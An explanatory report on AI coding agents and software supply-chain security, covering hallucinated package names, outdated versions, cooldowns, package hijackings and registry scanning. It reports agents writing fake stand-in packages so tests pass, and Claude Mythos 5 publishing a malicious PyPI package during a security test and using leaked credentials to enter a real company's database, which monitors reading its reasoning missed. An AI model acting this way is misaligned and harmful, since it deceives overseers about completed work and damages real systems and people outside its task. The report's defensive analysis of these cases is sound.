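People who send AI-written fixes have published more about them than the people who receive them have. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-written patches with "net-negative value" once they count the time spent sorting and reviewing them. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, who add that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

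Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) gives a more encouraging account. It covers the first week of a project in which the security company used OpenAI's models to help open-source maintainers. The company's engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers had already merged 37 of them. That is a high rate for a week, but human experts had checked the findings and worked with the maintainers. Many of the pull requests added tests or other improvements rather than fixing a vulnerability.

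The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking package, wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of a private report of several flaws, so they didn't need machine-written patches. An accurate report may be more useful than a finished patch to maintainers who know their code well.

Getting accurate reports takes work, because models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless someone gives them the project's security guidelines. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Otherwise, the maintainers would have had to filter the findings themselves.

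### Hurried patches and outages

A correct fix for a vulnerability can still break something else, and the risk grows when organisations install many patches quickly. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within about a week. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that this can also cause failures.

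The clearest example came after AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the National Security Agency's outage to the patching that followed, saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

The link to AI in these cases is the discovery of the flaws. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported that AI had written the patches. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer. The government and several of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

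The number of patches has grown. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded another security company, said in the same report that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

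Not all of that hurry is necessary. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of them. An organisation could install the patches for those 1,363 at once and test most of the others properly first. But attackers can start using a flaw while its patch is still being tested, and AI has helped them do this faster too.

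## The packages and versions that coding agents choose

An organisation usually gets a patch by moving to a newer version of a package. A coding agent that adds a dependency has to choose both a package and a version, and it may choose both from memory. At the pottery studio, the agent might name a calendar package that has never existed, or a real one in a version with a flaw that the maintainers fixed two years ago. The test of the calendar button could easily pass with the old version, and nothing in the pull request would look wrong.

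### Packages that don't exist

When a model hallucinates a package name, the installation usually fails with a harmless error. But almost anyone can publish a package on npm or PyPI. If an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent packages. In April 2026, five models each answered almost 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript, for a total of 199,840 answers. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model had written the rest. Spracklen and colleagues had put the same questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024, so the two sets of results are comparable.

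It is hard to establish that a package doesn't exist. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov compared names with saved lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. He also counted some correct code as wrong, because a package and the code that loads it can have different names. For example, Python programmers install the image library pillow but load it with "import PIL". For the November 2026 version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and treated a name as missing only if all the results agreed. A package that somebody created after the model had named it still counted as hallucinated. The corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

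| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | Share of answers with a hallucinated package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions.

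In the older study, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for models with publicly available weights. DeepSeek V3.2, which has public weights, now does about as well as current commercial models. The best commercial models have barely improved on the older study's lowest rate of 3.59 percent.

These rates may not match what developers see. The models answered from memory, while a coding agent can search the registry and notice its mistake. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. Some rarer mismatches between package names and import names still count as errors, which would make the rates too high. The rates also depend on the type of question: questions written by a model produced roughly twice the error rate of those from Stack Overflow.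 All five models now have newer successors.

### The 104 names that every model invented

Together, the five models invented 2,282 different package names. All five invented 104 of them, and exactly four invented another 128. By Churilov's counts, the 104 names common to all five make up less than 5 percent of the different names but 42 percent of all mentions of hallucinated packages.

This is more direct evidence of shared failure than Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results. Models can choose the same wrong exam answer by chance, but the number of plausible package names is practically unlimited, so models making independent mistakes would hardly ever invent the same one.

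Two programmers at unrelated companies, using assistants from different vendors, could also try to install the same nonexistent package, so a single malicious registration of that name could reach customers of four AI companies. Review by a different model may not help much, since the reviewer might have named the same package. Churilov didn't test reviewers, so nobody knows how often they would miss these names. Some reviewers, such as Copilot, skip the files in which projects list their dependencies.

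Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the distinct names in their study came from only one of the 16 models. This is compatible with Churilov's result because the two figures measure different things. A count of distinct names gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a hundred times. Many of the older models were also weak, and together they invented 205,474 names, most of which may have been one-off errors. Churilov doesn't report how many of the 2026 names came from only one model, so the two studies can't show whether overlap has grown. Both are consistent with a large number of one-off inventions and a small core that many models share. The core is more dangerous because it is predictable, but it is also easier to defend against, since reserving 104 names in a registry is far more practical than reserving 205,474.

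A model from a different vendor may still invent the same package names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped more than any other pair, with both inventing 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, both from Anthropic, were among the least alike, with an overlap of about 18 percent. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite tendency on exam questions, where models from the same company agreed on more errors.

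Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names. Models from different companies may have learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name. They may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Both explanations are plausible, and more than half of the shared names are close to the name of a real package, but the study didn't test either explanation. If the cause is in the text that every company trains on, one company correcting its own model won't stop the other companies' models from producing the shared names.

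Not all of the 104 names are open to attackers. Four are in a part of npm where only one organisation can publish. PyPI also prohibits certain names. Its security team reviewed an earlier, somewhat longer list and found that outsiders could still register 41 of the PyPI names. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the npm names were open.

### How many of the names somebody registered

Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1 percent. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and registries sometimes register names to protect them, so a registration isn't proof of an attack.

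The list of shared names had been public by accident for those six months, which gave the study an unplanned test of whether publicity attracts attackers. One of the 104 names on the list gained a package, compared with 24 of the 2,178 names not on it, which is almost the same rate. This is weak evidence that publishing such names is safe, because few people may have seen the list and the study was too small to reliably detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10 percent.

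At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware. Thirteen are now harmless placeholders on npm that keep anyone else from using the names. The other ten were on PyPI, which has deleted the packages. Models may have learned these names from text written while the malware was available. Or the attackers may have chosen names that sound plausible to people, and models generate such names too.

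A rate of 1 percent in six months suggests that slopsquatting is still much rarer than hallucination. But attackers could do more damage by registering one name that several models often suggest than by registering hundreds that a single model invented once.

### Asking a registry and asking another model

All five of Churilov's models invented each of the 104 names at least once, so even a unanimous vote among them would not have been good evidence that one of those packages existed. A registry lookup uses a record that doesn't depend on any model's training, so it returns the same result whichever model wrote the code and however plausible the name sounds.

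*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared registry information with self-review as ways to reduce invented packages. The researchers asked eight small models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. Without either defense, the models invented 29.7 percent of the packages on average. When the prompt included related entries from the registry, the rate fell to 18.1 percent. When each model instead criticised and revised its own list, the rate fell only to 25.6 percent. The researchers got the same improvement without any review by making the models always choose the most probable next word.

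Neither method was reliable. Self-review helped one Llama model in all four languages but made several other models worse. The registry entries helped with Python, Ruby and Rust, but for JavaScript they raised the rate in seven of the eight models. A model can misuse or ignore the information in these entries, but a lookup that blocks the installation of packages missing from the registry doesn't depend on how the model responds. The models tested were far weaker than the ones in current coding agents, and Djire and colleagues didn't test review by a different model.

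Even a lookup that blocks missing packages shows only that a package exists. In November, it would have accepted the 25 names that somebody had registered since April, as well as the 13 npm placeholders, whose names had once belonged to malware. To judge whether a package is safe, a team also needs to know, for example, who publishes it, how many projects use it and whether anyone has reported it.

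Checking a package's age also helps, because a model can't have learned in training about a package created after the training ended. If the model names such a package without having searched for it, the match is at best a coincidence. A simple program could flag these cases by comparing the package's creation date with the date the model's training ended.

A lookup that finds no package also has to give the agent a sensible next step. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes agents that had to set up projects needing a package they couldn't obtain. The agents usually wrote a stand-in with just enough code for the project's tests to pass. In the studio's case, a stand-in for the calendar package might always return the date that the test expects.

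One of the systems, SetupX, uses additional AI agents to check whether the setup works, but it still recorded most of these runs as successes. In one comparison, the agent built a stand-in in all 16 runs when it had no rule against doing so. With a rule in its instructions, it built one in 15 of 24 runs. The most effective remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simpler system that Matter built to test this, two models built no stand-ins in 16 runs.

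### Real packages in versions with known flaws

Most of the packages that agents choose exist, but the version also matters. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. It compared each version that a pull request introduced with the public warnings that existed when the pull request was opened, so flaws that came to light later didn't count against the pull request's author.

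| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, versions with known flaws | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that removed known flaws | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

The agents made slightly more changes that introduced known flaws than changes that removed them, whereas the humans removed known flaws considerably more often than they introduced them.

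A safe version was available for 87 percent of the agents' flawed choices and 83 percent of the humans', so most were avoidable. The agents' mistakes were harder to fix. In 37 percent of cases, the nearest safe version was a major upgrade, which often requires changes to the program, compared with 13 percent for humans. This may be because agents choose older versions, but Singla and colleagues didn't measure the versions' age. However, a larger share of the flaws that humans introduced were critical.

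The comparison does not show that a human would have chosen better versions for the same task. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the two groups did similar work, and their figures suggest the work differed, since the humans changed almost ten dependencies per pull request and the agents fewer than two. A developer who spends an afternoon updating old packages will remove more known flaws than an agent told to add a button. Removing a flawed dependency also counts as fixing it, and the humans removed about 23,700 dependencies, compared with the agents' 15,700. Some of the humans' large positive score could therefore come from removing dependencies that were no longer needed.

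The gap between 2.46 and 1.64 percent is less sensitive to this problem because it covers only versions that somebody chose to introduce. But a few very large pull requests could still affect it, and the task may limit which versions will work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI Codex opened 21,799 of the agents' pull requests, about 65 percent, and Claude Code opened only 459. So the result is mostly about Codex and a few other products in the first half of 2025.

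### How often agents add a dependency

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) analyzed 26,760 agent-written pull requests from the same collection, covering four groups of languages. Only 1.3 percent added a new dependency. Agents often used packages that a project already had, and the packages they added were largely for testing and other development work. A flaw in a testing tool is less likely to reach customers, although a malicious tool can still do harm on the developer's machine.

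If agents rarely add dependencies, they have fewer opportunities to install a hallucinated package. But the two studies differ on how rare these additions are. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, while Singla and colleagues classed 45 percent of the agents' 53,277 changes as additions, or about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang excluded lock files, which list indirect as well as direct dependencies, and this could account for some of the gap if Singla and colleagues included them. Twist and Zhang may also have missed some additions, since they found only nine pull requests that added a dependency among 7,480 in JavaScript and TypeScript, whose programmers use many packages. The 1.3 percent figure is therefore probably best treated as a lower estimate.

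The agents specified a version for 75 percent of the dependencies they added. Twist and Zhang regard this as good practice, and it makes a program behave the same way each time somebody builds it. But an agent that specifies a version from memory may choose an old one.

### Ten models and the same old versions

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, asking them to write a version number next to each package. The models tended to choose the same old versions. The package requests, which programs use to fetch web pages, has more than 50 published versions, but when the models gave a version for it, they chose 2.31.0 about 75 percent of the time. For most models, the typical version was released more than a year before the model's training data ended, and for one model it was released 31 months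 before.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an older version has had more time to appear in documentation and other people's code. Newer training data doesn't necessarily solve this, since the model with the most recent data had the longest lag.

Depending on the model, between 37 and 56 percent of the answers included at least one version with a known flaw. Most of those flaws had been public before the model's training ended, so a model may recommend a version even when its training data contains a warning against it.

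These percentages are too high to apply to Python code in general, because the researchers used only packages with at least one recorded flaw. They also overstate the agreement between models. When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release and, if it was flawed, counted it as the model's choice. The flawed version that models most often shared was a release of the web framework Django that was too new for most of them to have learned about. Filling in the newest release can't explain the agreement on older ones, though. At least nine of the ten models specified version 2.31.0 of the requests package, which has known flaws.

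About 10 percent of the version numbers had never existed. An invented version is less dangerous than an invented package. Normally only a package's owners can publish new versions of it, so the installation just fails.

A shared preference for old versions is also a problem for AI review, because a reviewer trained on thousands of programs that use requests 2.31.0 may well not flag it. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to choose safe versions hardly improved the results, but giving them suitable version numbers from an outside source substantially reduced flawed choices.

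### A program that insists on the latest version

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that checks package versions while the agent is working. The check is an ordinary program, although Monperrus argued for agent reviewers in *The End of Code Review*. When an agent tries to save a file that lists dependencies, YUL pauses the write and looks up each package in its registry. If the listed version is out of date, YUL blocks the write and gives the agent the latest version number. If the package doesn't exist, YUL tells the agent to use a real one. It checks the agent's next attempt the same way.

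The researchers tested YUL on 60 small programming tasks that didn't mention any package. They ran each task three times with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and three times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, a similar product. Without YUL, Opus specified an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs that used the relevant package (29 percent), and DeepSeek did so in 54 of 139 (39 percent).

Much of this came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating builds and tests, where both agents used outdated versions in all 30 runs. GitHub Actions has no command that looks up the latest version, so the agents relied on memory. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. Neither agent used an outdated version in any npm or PyPI run, mainly because the usual commands there fetch the latest release by default. A well-designed tool can therefore prevent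 the problem even when the model's memory is out of date.

The agents started with an outdated version about as often with YUL as without it, but YUL's feedback led to the latest release in 39 of 42 such runs for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. In two of the five remaining runs, YUL didn't recognise an unusual way of listing a dependency. In a third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the last two, DeepSeek rejected YUL's correct recommendation, and its responses described the recommended version as nonexistent and the message as a possible attempt to manipulate the model.

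DeepSeek's suspicion had some basis, because attackers do plant instructions in text that agents read. OpenCode passed on YUL's message as an ordinary error, without identifying its source. Claude Code labeled it as coming from a check the user had installed, and Opus followed it without objection. A trustworthy source of facts is of little use to an agent that can't tell it from an attacker, but the check can still block the outdated version.

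Sharma and colleagues counted outdated versions, but an older version can be safe, and some projects need one because the latest release doesn't work with the rest of their software. The researchers demonstrated YUL's check for hallucinated packages once, with a package that didn't exist, and YUL blocked it. If an attacker had already registered the name, YUL would have accepted the latest version of the malicious package, a limit it shares with any other lookup.

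### The newest release or one that others have tried

Requiring the latest version protects a program from old flaws, but it also means installing new releases before anyone has had much time to examine them. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot has instead waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, a delay called a cooldown (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

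The argument for a cooldown is that somebody usually notices soon after attackers take over a popular package. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents, in which a short wait could have kept out most of the malicious releases that registries removed quickly. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, eight of which gave attackers a window of less than a week. Both analyses cover only attacks that people discovered, so they can't show how many malicious releases go unnoticed for longer. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or against a compromised build system.

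Few projects had chosen a cooldown before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, and found that 135 had tried one. The most common setting was seven days. Where Tanaka and colleagues could identify the reason for adding a cooldown, it was nearly always security, and many projects had added one because an automated checker warned them that it was missing.

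The blog post *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) questions whether the practice is effective and objects that it makes users wait longer for bug fixes and vulnerability patches, often when they need them urgently. Sharma and colleagues similarly complain that cooldowns keep projects on outdated versions for longer. Another concern is that nobody will find the malware if everybody waits. Automated scanners and security researchers can examine a release without installing it in a product, so a cooldown doesn't depend entirely on less cautious users. But if a problem appears only in real use, somebody has to use the release before it can be found.

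The strongest of these objections is that cooldowns delay urgent patches, but the tools largely allow for this. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, whatever the cooldown. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Dependabot, Renovate and Hex can all end the cooldown early when a security advisory calls for the newer version. This works only if someone has published an advisory, so a release that fixes a flaw without one is delayed like any other.

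For ordinary updates, the two policies can largely be reconciled. The models that Wang and colleagues tested typically chose versions released nine to 31 months before their training data ended. Moving from one of those to last week's release provides nearly all the benefit of moving to today's. A tool like YUL could require the newest release that is at least a week old, with an exception for security fixes. This would still correct the agent's outdated choices and would avoid most of the short-lived attacks.

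A cooldown offers less protection against a hallucinated package that somebody has registered. People notice a malicious release of a popular package quickly because many projects install it and many scanners check it. A new package with hardly any users may attract no attention in its first week, so its age is weak evidence that it is safe.

Where a team sets the cooldown also matters, because Dependabot's delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. An agent that installs a package directly will bypass it. A setting in the package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, covers both people and agents. According to Nesbitt, npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other package managers offered one by September 2026. But an older version of the package manager pnpm ignored the setting without a warning, so a team could believe it had a cooldown when it had none. The latest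 major versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

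## Malicious packages in public registries

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware on PyPI arrives in newly published packages. An attack of this kind depends on somebody choosing to install the package. Taking over an established package can do far more damage, because its users receive the malicious version as an ordinary update. Many of the serious incidents of 2025 and 2026 were takeovers.

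### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a set of tools for building and testing JavaScript projects, is installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the maintainers' account of the attack on Nx, and Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* describes the events that led up to it.

- **August 21:** A pull request introduced a security flaw into one of the scripts that automate work on the project. About six hours later, the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the flaw in public.
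- **August 22:** The maintainers tried to undo the change, but attackers could still reach the faulty script.
- **August 24:** An attacker used the flaw to steal the credential with which Nx published to npm.
- **August 26:** The attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Members of the community raised the alarm, and the packages were gone after four hours.

The malicious versions collected passwords and other secrets from developers' machines and posted them in public GitHub repositories. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 of these repositories. Two days later, attackers were using leaked credentials in a second wave of attacks, according to the security company StepSecurity.

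The malware also tried to use AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini, that it found on victims' machines. StepSecurity calls this the first known case of malware using developers' command-line AI tools. A coding agent often has permission to read large parts of its owner's machine, which makes it useful to an intruder.

Nx requires the owners of the relevant code to approve every pull request. Their review didn't stop the faulty script, but a good AI reviewer might have, since Khan needed only a few hours to spot the problem. Nobody reviewing pull requests could have caught the malicious versions, though, because the attacker published them directly to npm. Those releases lacked the provenance attestation that Nx's build system normally adds, which is how the maintainers knew the releases weren't theirs. npm doesn't block packages without one, so people could still install them. Nx now requires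 a person to approve every release.

Three weeks later, a worm automated this kind of theft. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) describes how it stole publishing credentials and used them to spread to more packages. This method doesn't require AI. The worm also infected packages from the security company CrowdStrike. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, puts the total at more than 500 packages, but that may be too high because Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) gives a similar figure for three attacks combined.

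### Cline, February 2026

Cline is a coding agent that can be installed as an npm package. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces an attack on that package to another agent, which the company had set up to save its staff work.

- **December 21, 2025:** Cline put a Claude agent in charge of sorting the problem reports that users file on GitHub. The agent's settings gave outsiders a route to Cline's publishing credentials.
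- **January 1, 2026:** Khan, who had also spotted the flaw in Nx, reported this one privately. Cline didn't act on the report.
- **February 9:** Khan made the flaw public. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm.
- **February 17:** Somebody used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. It was available for about eight hours.

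People downloaded that version about 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity figures reported by The Hacker News (2026). It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without users' consent. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory, rates the severity as low because the attacker changed nothing else. That rating fits the damage done, but the same access would have let the attacker steal credentials, as in the Nx attack.

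A simple program could have flagged the release. StepSecurity points out that Cline's releases normally came from an automated system and carried provenance attestations, while this one came from a user account and had none.

In both attacks, an outsider had warned of the flaw before anyone exploited it, but the maintainers' fix was incomplete. Cline would have found its mistake by testing whether the old credential still worked, but not by reviewing code more carefully, because the code was correct.

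### LiteLLM and Telnyx, early 2026

Attackers obtained publishing credentials through a compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. They then published versions of two packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, that stole more credentials. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies, and Telnyx is a package for phone and messaging services. PyPI doesn't report any use of AI in the attack.

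PyPI's incident report gives unusually exact detection times.

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| From upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| From first report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Thirteen users reported the LiteLLM package. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package automatically, using a system that gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers. Telnyx still took longer than LiteLLM to be quarantined after the first report, perhaps because the system depends on people sending in reports.

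The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in those two and a half hours. The number of victims was probably much lower, since automated build systems may download the same package many times a day. PyPI responded quickly by its usual standards, but still too slowly to prevent a large exposure.

### The August 2026 campaign and hallucinated names

Between August 4 and 6, 2026, somebody published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks such packages, catalogued them. The packages could steal data and give an attacker remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux machines. The count reflects the attacker's effort rather than the harm, because new packages with unfamiliar names may attract very few users.

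The headline of Loupia's article attributes the campaign to AI hallucinations, but other accounts describe the names differently. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) reports AI-written package descriptions and names that imitate well-known packages. Security Arsenal's *800 Malicious npm Packages Delivering Cross-Platform RAT and Infostealer* (2026) quotes McCarty's phrase "AI slop squatted" and explains it as random, machine-generated names. An attacker can easily ask a model to make up 800 plausible names, but slopsquatting requires that coding agents suggest those names to other people.

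The attacker behind the August campaign doesn't seem to have relied on names that models commonly invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 had since been registered and 13 were npm placeholders for former malware. Even if all 38 had come from the campaign, they would make up less than 5 percent of its 800 packages. Other models may invent other names, so a coding agent could still have requested some of the 800 by mistake.

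Particle.news' *‘PhantomRaven’ Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* summarises a similar claim by Koi Security about an earlier campaign. The 126 packages had more than 86,000 downloads, but that total doesn't measure how many came from hallucinations, because people also mistype names and security companies download new packages to test them.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

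In one case, an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic first described the incident on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In September, it published a longer assessment that revised its first judgement.

In the test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test. Claude found a document instructing the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. The name came from the test materials, but a hallucinated package name creates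 the same danger.

Claude spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually registered with a disposable email address. PyPI now rejects addresses it identifies as disposable, a check that might have stopped this attempt.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database. Anthropic learned of the incident only in late July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's own models.

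The 15 installations are some evidence that malware would still be found if every user observed a cooldown, since scanners installed an unknown package within an hour. But running suspicious code is risky for the scanner too, and in this case it gave the attacker access to a security company.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

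Anthropic's experiments support the revision:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly done so only three times.
- When researchers replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but took harmful actions about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.
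- A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action. If the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40 percent of the time.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. It found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide its actions or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. It also found no single cause of the behavior in the model's training.

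Anthropic also tested whether its AI monitors would have caught the incident. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught it, but monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed it because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Using a different model as the monitor may not prevent this kind of shared failure, since the false belief passed from one model to the other in writing. An AI reviewer that reads a coding agent's explanation of its code could be misled in the same way.

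### Why review of a change misses its dependencies

A malicious release of the calendar package the pottery studio uses can get past both the package's maintainers and the studio's reviewer without either seeing its code. The maintainers review changes to their repository, but an attacker can bypass that review by publishing directly to npm without a pull request, as the attackers who hijacked Nx and Cline did. The studio's reviewer sees only that the project uses a well-known package.

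Often the studio's reviewer won't see even that, because if the project accepts any recent version of the package, a routine rebuild can bring in new code without any change at the studio to review. LiteLLM, for example, is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, and PyPI estimated from downloads during the attack that 40 to 50 percent of installs were fetching the newest version automatically.

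A lock file closes part of this gap. It records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If anybody alters the package, the checksum no longer matches and the installation fails. New code then arrives only when somebody updates the lock file, which normally produces a pull request. But that pull request shows version numbers and checksums rather than the package's code, and a matching checksum proves only that the package hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded. If the studio had updated its lock file while a malicious release was available, the file could have recorded that release.

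An AI reviewer could download each new version of a package and read what had changed, which would be better than reading version numbers. It would have to do this before anyone installs the package, because the malware in the Nx and LiteLLM attacks ran during installation.

Other defences work when a package is released or installed. GitHub describes several that it introduced in 2026. Since May, maintainers can require a person to approve each npm release after an automated system submits it. Version 12 of npm stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it. The table gives a rough judgement of which defences would have stopped each attack.

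| Defence | Nx | Cline | LiteLLM and Telnyx | August campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the user's own code changes | No | No | No | Only if the reviewer questioned the package name |
| A maintainer's approval of each release | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, because the attacker published the packages as their owner |
| npm's block on installation scripts | Probably | Yes | No, because it doesn't cover PyPI | No, because the malware didn't need them |
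| A three-day wait before installing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The three-day wait works best because all the hijacked releases were gone within eight hours. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, reports that one public database classifies most malicious packages within three days of release.

### Scanning by registries and security companies

Scanning for malware at the registry is sensible because one scan can protect everyone who would otherwise install the package, but the volume of packages makes this difficult. In April 2026, GitHub reported that people published more than 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of these contained malicious code. It scanned every version, but a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted on it, because even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

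Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 packages are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 270 correct alarms and 297 false ones. Because more than half of the alarms would be false, a registry can't simply block every package that a scanner or a model flags.

Until recently, npm made packages available first and removed malicious ones later. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (July 28, 2026) announces that npm now scans packages before making them available. Scans typically take about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Publishers may be able to appeal a block. Developers of legitimate security tools, which can resemble malware, now have to declare what their packages do.

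OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but criticizes GitHub for not publishing a detection rate, false-alarm rate or start date. It predicts that the scanner will catch crude and familiar malware but miss more careful attacks. It also argues that GitHub can't promise a decision in five minutes and still have a person check every detection. The criticism about missing information is fair, but the timing argument is weaker because GitHub describes five minutes as typical rather than guaranteed, and npm can hold a suspicious package for longer.

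The August campaign began a week after the announcement. Without a start date for the scanning, outsiders can't tell whether npm wasn't yet scanning every new package before release or the scanner missed nearly 800 malicious ones.

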